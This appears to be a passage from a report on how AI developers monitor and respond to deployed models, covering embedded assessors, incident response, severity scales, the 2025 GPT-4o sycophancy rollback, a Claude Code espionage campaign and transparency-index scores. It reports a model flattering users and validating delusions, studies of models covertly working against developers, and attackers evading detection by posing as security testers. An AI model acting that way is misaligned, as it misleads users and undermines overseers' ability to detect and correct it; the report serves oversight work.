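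The count could have risen by 55% with no change in harm. Suppose AI contributed to 100,000 harmful events in each of the two years, and the database recorded 0.233% of them in the first year and 0.362% in the second. The count would go from 233 to 362. The database might record a larger share because more journalists write about AI, because people have learned to suspect that a chatbot played a part in an event, or because it has more editors. The number of people using AI also grew, so the risk per conversation could have fallen even if incidents really increased.

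Incidents can also become more common without the count rising. The first lawyers to cite court cases invented by a chatbot made headlines around the world, but later ones attracted much less attention. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked their CV, so journalists have nothing to report. The totals also give a death the same weight as an embarrassing reply from a shop's chatbot. The databases are therefore more useful as collections of cases to learn from than as a measure of how much harm AI does.

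### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with employee-like access inside a developer. Earlier evaluators mostly tested models without seeing much of the company that built them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports giving outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during training) of its o3 model and the final release candidates.

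The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is convincing because the main model involved was internal and testing a finished product wouldn't show whether the company's monitors were running.

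In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier developers promised to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic began with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Assessors can examine that material and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

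These terms clearly improve on the previous ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, they worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions, but readers had to trust that an unfavourable review would also have been published.

METR's first big report under closer access showed how much a developer can still withhold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

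METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

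OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The scope and terms differ considerably between assessors:

| Assessor and developer | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access for six people | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
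| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, subject to OpenAI's redactions and delays |
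| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Redactions possible, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

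Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the work, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over OpenAI will see results that the public can't.

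Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this the main problem. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported that the limits on the pilot might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such behaviour.

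The pilots are also short. A six-week visit can establish whether a company's tests are good at the time, but the company may train a new model soon afterwards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Some doubts about assessors' independence would remain even with better access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably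 have to withdraw.

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one conflict of interest but not the social ones. Its public statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence suggests that it is willing to embarrass the company. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them.

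Embedded assessors don't replace the other channels either. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the assessors are unlikely to learn what happened to a customer who followed a model's bad advice.

### Who may tell an assessor what

Assessors learn a lot by talking to staff, but a dispute at OpenAI showed that these conversations may be risky for the employee. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team around the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

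OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

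The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a joint letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

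In the letter, they also denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or greatly reducing outside auditors' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the worst of these fears did not come true.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence or the rules it says the three broke. Both accounts could be partly true in Korbak's case. A company may reasonably require staff to send certain documents through a particular channel, and an employee whose job is to answer an assessor's questions may reasonably think an answer is allowed. But an employee who has watched colleagues lose their jobs without a public explanation has a strong reason to tell an assessor as little as possible.

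Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with part of this problem. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These terms protect OpenAI from rumours and give it some control over which remarks become public. They don't settle what employees may say to Apollo, but a developer could agree written rules with its assessor on what staff may discuss, whom they should ask when unsure, and how the developer will protect someone who makes an honest mistake.

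## Responding to an incident

When an alert or an outside report looks serious, the developer has to act before it has all the facts. Most of the procedure for responding comes from cybersecurity, where companies have long kept teams on call to deal with break-ins.

### From alert to closure

A full response has eight steps:

1. Confirm the event. Staff look for the behaviour in the logs or try to reproduce it. They also rule out authorised tests, which can set off the same alarms as an attack.
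2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the relevant conversations, the model version, its settings and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) before an update or routine deletion removes them.
3. Grade the severity, which determines whom to wake up and how much disruption to accept.
4. Contain the harm, for instance by suspending an account, often before anyone knows the cause.
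5. Find the cause. It may lie in the model, the system prompt, a filter, a connected tool or the servers.
6. Correct it.
7. Check the correction. Staff repeat the test that exposed the fault and look for new faults that the repair introduced.
8. Tell the people affected what happened and what they need to do, then close the incident with a written review.

The order of these steps is flexible. If an agent is deleting files, staff should stop it before grading the incident. But a hasty shutdown can destroy evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends cutting off the agent's access while saving a snapshot of its working environment and memory, and logging each decision.

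The cause can be hard to find even when the symptom is obvious. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software running Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. The following August they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the company undid the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, after noticing complaints that fitted the same bug. When a fault appears in one model, it makes sense to check every other model that shares the faulty component.

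Checking that a rare fault has been fixed takes as many attempts as reproducing it, because a few clean results are weak evidence. Staff can then add the test to the set that every later version must pass.

A notice can help users long before the company can fully explain the problem. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic posted updates on a public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), while it was still investigating, and published the technical account after the fixes. Deployers also need the affected model version and dates to work out which of their customers received bad answers.

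### Grading severity

Researchers have built several severity scales for AI, but most would be awkward for an on-call team to use. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses data from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which gives each incident 30 ratings from 0 to 5, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories. On the scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the top level for physical harm starts at more than a million deaths, so almost every incident a developer deals with would fall in the lower levels.

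A developer needs something quicker, such as this:

| Level | Harm | Reversibility | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or annoyance | Users can undo it themselves | One user |
| 2 | Distress or limited financial loss | The developer or deployer can undo it | Many users of one product |
| 3 | Serious injury or theft of sensitive data | Only partly reversible | Several products or organisations |
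| 4 | Death or breakdown of an essential service | Permanent | Beyond the developer's control, as with stolen weights |

Staff grade the harm twice, once for what has happened and once for what could plausibly happen if they did nothing. They use the higher grade. If reversibility or spread is at level 3 or above, they raise that grade by one level, up to a maximum of 4.

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and a pharmacist catches the mistake, the actual harm is level 1 but the potential harm is level 4. The near miss therefore gets the top grade, whereas averaging the two levels would have hidden how serious it was. A hiring model that unfairly lowers some applicants' rankings might start at level 2 and rise to 3 because several recruitment products use it.

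Estimates of potential harm are partly guesswork. A team under commercial pressure may guess low, and an anxious one may rate every incident at level 4. Writing down the events the estimate assumes, such as "the user takes the dose", lets a colleague challenge them.

For agents, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) defines reversibility more exactly, as whether the system has an operation that restores the earlier state. Creating a draft email is reversible because the user can discard it, but deleting a file is not if the storage system keeps no old versions. The paper's scale also accounts for whether the agent gave someone else lasting access, for example by sharing a password, even if this may not have caused visible damage yet.

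Some events should be escalated without being graded first. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes immediate escalation if a model helps with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, if someone steals its weights or if its developer loses control of it. The idea comes from World Health Organization rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. In such cases the developer may see the dangerous event but never the harm that follows, so a rule that required confirmed harm might never trigger escalation.

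Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Sudden, severe events were easy to grade, but harm that builds up from many small events was not. At its peak, the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 out of 5, so a team that graded complaints one at a time would never escalate them. The researchers therefore group incidents that share a cause and grade the group.

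Even then, their scale fits badly. They report that the Grok case escalated but did not reach level 4, their threshold for severe harm, in any single category. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The extra level for spread in the table above is a crude way around this problem.

### Possible corrections and what they cost users

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave the first systematic account of how a developer can restrict a model that people already use. Their options run from blocking individual users to destroying the model. The main ones, roughly from narrowest to broadest, are:

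| Correction | When it fits | Cost to people who depend on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | The developer can trace misuse to particular users | Colleagues on a shared account lose access, and a mistaken ban can halt a business |
| Limit the number of requests | The harm grows with volume, as with spam | Large legitimate jobs slow down or fail |
| Filter prompts or answers | The dangerous content is easy to recognise | Doctors and security researchers, for example, get refusals they shouldn't |
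| Restrict a feature | The fault depends on a tool, such as web browsing | Products built around that feature stop working |
| Prohibit a use | The model is unsafe for one purpose | Everyone using it for that purpose needs a replacement |
| Roll back to an earlier version | An update introduced the fault | Improvements disappear, and products adjusted to the new version may break |
| Withdraw the model | No narrower correction is good enough | Every product that relies on it stops, unless it has a fallback |

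Developers can combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company limits requests from everyone except customers it has listed in advance, such as emergency services. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that deployers may also need to disable affected applications or cut compromised connections while the provider revokes access or returns to a version it knows to be safe.

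O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should also allow for emergency corrections, because a guarantee of constant service could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too early.

Withdrawing a model harms users more as they come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many people could build anything on them. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o as part of a product launch, not because of an incident, but users still lost something they relied on. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*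 (2026) called the loss without notice "a huge blow to business". OpenAI brought the model back after users protested and retired it later.

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because it has no control over the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove a filter or retrain the model to undo its safety training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open models from their framework, calling the restrictions largely unenforceable for them. For open models, the last reliable chance to prevent a dangerous release is before publication.

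There is little evidence on which corrections work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from incident databases and used a language model to classify the responses reported in the press, including feature restrictions, investigations, compensation and denial. The researchers warn that they did not check whether organisations did what was reported or promised, or whether it reduced the harm.

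### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

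OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally looked good in standard evaluations and in an A/B test. In that test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions.

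The model's sycophancy probably improved the A/B result, since people often like flattery. A direct test would have been fairly simple. Testers could submit the same mediocre essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and measure how much higher the model marks the user's. If the gap is larger than with the previous version, the update has made the model more sycophantic.

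The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version was too sycophantic, and that management approved it because users came back more often. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, people with relevant expertise had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to metrics.

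Users revealed ChatGPT's sycophancy, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was even supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was sure that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. It published its first explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May.

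Once OpenAI was sure, it responded quickly and sensibly, with a partial correction within hours and a more thorough one later. But a rollback can only make a model as good as the earlier version. According to The Decoder, OpenAI returned to the March version, which also had problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI also made the fault harder for outsiders to identify by not announcing the update, which it had expected to be subtle. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when quantitative results are good.

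### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, while presenting its work as legitimate security testing. A handful of the attacks succeeded.

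Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and worked with the authorities as it gathered useful information. It also informed industry partners and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

Banning accounts one by one may warn the attackers that someone is watching. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes leave attackers undisturbed for a while to learn who they are and what they want. Waiting is hard to justify while the attackers are stealing data from other organisations, so Anthropic's choice to ban accounts during the investigation seems right.

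The bans also couldn't secure the victims' systems. The attackers had stolen passwords that they could use without Claude, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed lasting access to other teams. Only the victims could shut the attackers out, so notifying them was at least as important as the bans. Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 30 organisations it notified or how quickly.

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Some delay was reasonable, since victims needed time to secure their systems and early publicity could have helped the attackers hide. But other potential targets had to wait for the public warning unless Anthropic or the authorities contacted them privately. The next day, Anthropic corrected its statement that the attack had run at thousands of requests per second. At the peak, the attackers had made thousands of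 requests in total, often several per second.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic on 26 November to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told the resulting hearing that the attackers had invested heavily in evading Anthropic's detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. That may explain how far they got, but Anthropic's report gives no date for their first misuse of Claude, so outsiders can't calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed.

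### How responses fail

A developer can't easily recognise a fault if it doesn't know how its model normally performs. On 5 August 2025, for example, a bug began sending 0.8% of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Users complained, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. A routine change on 29 August made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

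A baseline is much more useful if staff can break it down by server, model version and recent change. Suppose users normally complain about 1% of answers, but about 20% of answers from the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are sent to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises only to about 1.15%, which is easy to dismiss as noise. If the company compares servers, it will see that one group's complaint rate is 20 times the other's.

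Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, introduced on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026, that made Claude Code worse. Anthropic took 34, 15 and 4 days to undo them. Its evaluations didn't at first reproduce the problems users were reporting. Each change also affected different requests at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

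For harms that never stop completely, developers can also use a baseline to decide when to act. Banks expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set level. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers similarly respond to abnormal rises in the rate of psychological harm from chatbots. However, a bad baseline can come to seem acceptable. Comparing the April update of GPT-4o with the March version might have exposed the increase in sycophancy, but not the sycophancy that was already there.

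A response can also stall because nobody knows who is allowed to order a rollback. In the GPT-4o case, the experts who had doubts evidently couldn't stop the release on their own. OpenAI hasn't said who approved the rollback, so it isn't clear whether getting permission took up any of the time between Sunday, when the company was certain of the problem, and Monday, when the rollback began.

O'Brien and colleagues describe an emergency scenario in which a model starts behaving strangely at 1 a.m. and an automatic limit cuts off all but essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has found signs of a hack, but the chief executive is asleep. The team's lead consults the response plan and shuts the model down without further approval. O'Brien and colleagues also mention Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production. It seems sensible to let many people stop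 a model but require senior approval and new tests to restart it, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous model running.

An incident response plan has to exist before the emergency. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures, partly because the company promised in its framework to develop them instead of describing ones already in place.

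Finally, a company can make a slow response look fast by starting the clock only when it becomes certain. The GPT-4o correction took anything from two days to more than four weeks, depending on where one starts:

| Start of the clock | Time until OpenAI completed the rollback |
|---|---|
| First worrying emails from users, March | At least four weeks |
| Release of the update begins, 24 April | About five days |
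| OpenAI is sure of the fault, 27 April | About two days |

The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. These emails concerned earlier versions, so it would be unfair to count them against the response to the April update, but they were a warning about the same kind of behaviour.

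Anthropic did better in the espionage case, because it banned accounts while it was still working out the extent of the campaign. A developer can encourage early action by recording when the event began, when the first signal arrived, when someone judged it credible and when staff confirmed it. These times also matter for legal deadlines, which may start before the company is certain.

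## How transparency assessments score monitoring, and why the credit is partial

Customers, journalists and researchers rarely see the records of alerts, reviews and corrections that would show how well a developer monitors its models, so they mostly have to rely on what it publishes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and three other US universities, scores developers on these disclosures. In its December 2025 edition, the average company earned 43% of the points for post-deployment monitoring.

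### How the Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* has 100 indicators, and a company gets either one point or none for each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use and effects, including a group of seven on post-deployment monitoring. Each indicator has a one-line definition, longer notes on what a company must disclose, and an example of an answer that would pass.

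The Index team contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on its flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The team wrote the other six from public sources, which both human researchers and an AI agent searched. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among the companies that declined to take part. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

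Two researchers scored every answer independently. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 answers and settled those by discussion. Their agreement rate of 89.4% is good, but slightly less impressive than it sounds, because some agreement would occur by chance. The average initial score was about 31 out of 100, and two people who each passed 31% of answers at random would agree 57% of the time.

Each company then had a week to send a first response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 19 indicators. The average score rose by almost 10 points to about 41, so nearly a quarter of it came from this last stage.

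### The seven monitoring indicators

*A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), collects the scored reports, which contain the full notes. The table condenses the notes from CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* and adds the results for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Indicator | What a company must publish to pass | Does "we have none" also pass? | OpenAI | Anthropic |
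|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Which flaws are in and out of scope, how to submit them and what the rewards are | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Responsible disclosure policy | How outsiders can report a flaw, and what happens afterwards | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Safe harbour | Whether it promises not to take legal action against good-faith research, including research on AI flaws | Yes | Pass | Pass |
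| Security incidents | How to report an attack on the model or service, how fast the company responds, and when and whether it discloses the results | No | Pass | Pass |
| Misuse incidents | The same three things for people who use the model to cause harm | No | Fail | Fail |
| Coordination with government | Which government bodies it works with, and on what kinds of evaluation after deployment | Yes | Pass | Pass |
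| Feedback | How users can send feedback, and a summary of what they report | No | Fail | Fail |

The seven indicators mostly cover how outsiders can report problems and what the company says about incidents. None covers how a developer examines the use of its model, so a company doesn't have to say how many conversations its classifiers check, how many harmful ones they miss or how long a flagged case waits for a reviewer. The Index does give credit elsewhere for some of the work described earlier. For instance, Clio's results earned Anthropic a point under usage data.

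This group of indicators was new in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the indicators draw on proposals for safe harbours, the way companies report cybersecurity incidents, and governments' growing role in testing models before release. These are mostly arrangements between a developer and outsiders, which may be why the indicators hardly cover the developer's own monitoring.

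### The scores out of seven

| Company | Monitoring points | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 7 | The company |
| Writer | 6 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 5 | The company |
| OpenAI | 5 | The company |
| Amazon | 4 | The company |
| Anthropic | 4 | The Index team |
| Google | 3 | The company |
| Mistral | 3 | The Index team |
| Meta | 2 | The company |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, xAI | 0 each | The Index team |

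The 13 companies earned 39 of 91 possible points, or 43%. The credit is partial because companies pass some indicators and fail others, not because any indicator gives half a point. Anthropic's 57% means that it passed four of the seven indicators, not that it does 57% of what good monitoring requires. Each indicator is worth 14 percentage points of a company's score, and small differences between companies can depend on a single sentence on a website.

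The companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon together earned 22 of 28 points, or 79%, while the other nine earned 27%. The overall scores show a similar gap, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests this is because business customers take on some of the model's risks and ask for assurances before they buy. Consumers have little use for a disclosure policy when they choose a chatbot, even though they are most of the people who are in a mental health crisis or seeking medical advice.

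Developers of open-weight models scored higher than other developers on the Index as a whole but slightly lower on monitoring, where they earned 40% of the points and the others earned 45%.

### The point between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on six of the seven indicators, so the bug bounty accounts for the whole difference between them.

OpenAI passed because its programme had public rules on scope, exclusions and payments, which ranged from $200 to $20,000. The rules excluded false answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic's programme included Claude Opus 4 and covered flaws in the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic failed because the programme's terms weren't public.

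Anthropic's bounty was arguably the more relevant one for anybody worried about what a model does after release, but it scored nothing. Anthropic would have got the point even if it had run no bounty, provided it said so. The score is fair for an index of transparency, because outside researchers can't easily decide whether to spend weeks on a programme whose terms they can't read, but it is a poor guide to which company was learning more about its model.

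Anthropic now has public rules for a bounty on the HackerOne platform. These rules would earn the point today only if they cover its models as well as the security of its systems and user data.

Some points that both companies earned are weak too. The scoring notes on safe harbour say that protection should cover AI flaws as well as ordinary security bugs, and that it should depend on how researchers behave, with the company not the only judge of that. Anthropic's policy excludes tests of the model and protects only people who act in good faith "in our sole determination". Anthropic still earned the point, because a company can pass by clearly describing what protection is missing. OpenAI also passed, although the scorers found it unclear whether its safe harbour covered problems with the model.

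The two indicators on incidents produced a stranger result. Anthropic got the point on security incidents even though it told the Index team that it makes no promise to publish anything. Its policy promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and the company said that beyond this it commits only to respond "promptly". It argued that publishing incidents would show attackers its weak points and take up the time of security staff, who would have to reassure worried customers.

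Anthropic had published detailed reports of how people abused Claude, and it gives users an email address for reporting jailbreaks and other safety problems. It still got no point on misuse, because it had no stated policy on when it publishes such cases. Yet it passed where it had a policy that didn't promise any disclosure. Requiring a policy makes some sense, since a company that publishes cases only when it likes can leave out the embarrassing ones, but a reader would probably learn more from Anthropic's misuse reports than from most policies.

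OpenAI left the question about misuse unanswered, although it had been publishing reports on malicious uses of its models since 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic both failed on feedback because neither published a summary of what users report. OpenAI said it doesn't publish one, and Anthropic told the Index team that it was unable to provide one. The standard for passing was low, since IBM passed with a summary that said only that users mostly report problems with configuration files and chat templates, and ask for features such as more languages.

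### Full marks for IBM

Four of the seven indicators give the point to a company that discloses it does not have the measure in question. A developer with no bug bounty, no procedure for reporting flaws, no safe harbour and no contact with governments could therefore score 4 out of 7 by saying so publicly, level with Amazon and Anthropic and ahead of Google.

This rule has some justification. If a company says that it offers no safe harbour, a researcher can talk to a lawyer before testing its model, instead of having to guess about the company's policy. The admission also gives customers and journalists something definite to criticise. But because companies earn points for such admissions, the total score isn't a measure of monitoring.

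IBM's perfect score is the clearest example. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM got the government point by stating that it does not coordinate with any government body on evaluations after development. Its bug bounty point is based partly on a programme it was still setting up for Granite 4.0, the successor to the model the Index scored. IBM planned to pay up to $100,000 in the first year. Under the policy for its existing programme, IBM paid no bounties and excluded attacks designed to make the model misbehave.

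IBM's misuse policy also passed, though it commits the company to little. It covers uses of the model that cause "material" real-world harm, and IBM's executives decide what counts as material. The staff who handle these cases aim to respond within 48 hours or as soon as possible. IBM may then disclose the incident, but the policy doesn't require it to.

IBM doesn't monitor or log what customers type or what the models answer on watsonx.ai, its platform for businesses. Customers can monitor their own use with another IBM product. Many businesses would consider this a good arrangement, and IBM deserves credit for describing it plainly. IBM has the highest possible score for post-deployment monitoring, but it watches how people use its models less than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

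### What the government point shows

The government indicator is called "Post-deployment coordination with government", but its one-line definition covers only whether the developer coordinates evaluation with government bodies and doesn't specify when. The longer notes do cover evaluations after deployment, but the researchers said they included the indicator because of the growth in government testing *before* deployment. A company could reasonably be unsure which evaluations the indicator covers.

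The three companies whose evidence is set out here all passed, on very different grounds:

| Company | Evidence for the point | Evaluation after release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It gives early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3 to CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Testers from the same two bodies attacked its safeguards before and after deployment, and it used the results to strengthen them | Yes |
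| IBM | It says it does not coordinate with any government | No |

OpenAI described its arrangement as allowing "post-deployment evaluations", but it shares early checkpoints and launch candidates, which exist before a model is released, so the material is mostly for testing in advance. A government could keep testing a launch candidate after release, especially if it was identical to the final model, but OpenAI didn't say in its answer whether this happened. The scorers noted only that OpenAI had disclosed coordination with the two bodies.

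Anthropic's evidence is much better because it describes actual tests of a deployed system and what the company did with the results. If the indicator required this kind of evidence, Anthropic would keep its point and IBM would lose one. OpenAI would need to add a sentence about what the governments tested after the release.

Outsiders can therefore learn something about what happens after release from a testing agreement, but only if the company says the tests continue. Even then, the agreement doesn't show whether the developer reports problems it finds itself. Government testers look for faults by attacking a model, so they won't learn that a customer lost data or a user was hurt unless the developer tells them. When Anthropic worked with the authorities on the 2025 espionage campaign, it was coordinating with governments after deployment in the most useful way, but the indicator gives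 no credit for this because no evaluation was involved. A company could also meet the indicator through testing alone, without ever reporting an incident to a government.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also cautions that Chinese developers may work with their own government in ways that an American research team didn't think to ask about. Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored 0 for monitoring, but the Chinese authorities may still know something about their models.

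### Lower scores for usage and impact

Developers disclosed even less about how people use their models and what effects that use has. The five indicators on usage data cover topics such as the number of queries, the kinds of task and the countries where users live. Companies earned 16 of 65 points on these, or 25%. The seven indicators on impact mainly cover which products contain the model and who uses them, and companies earned 26 of 91 points, or 29%. Without IBM and Writer, the figures fall to 13% for usage data and 18% for impact.

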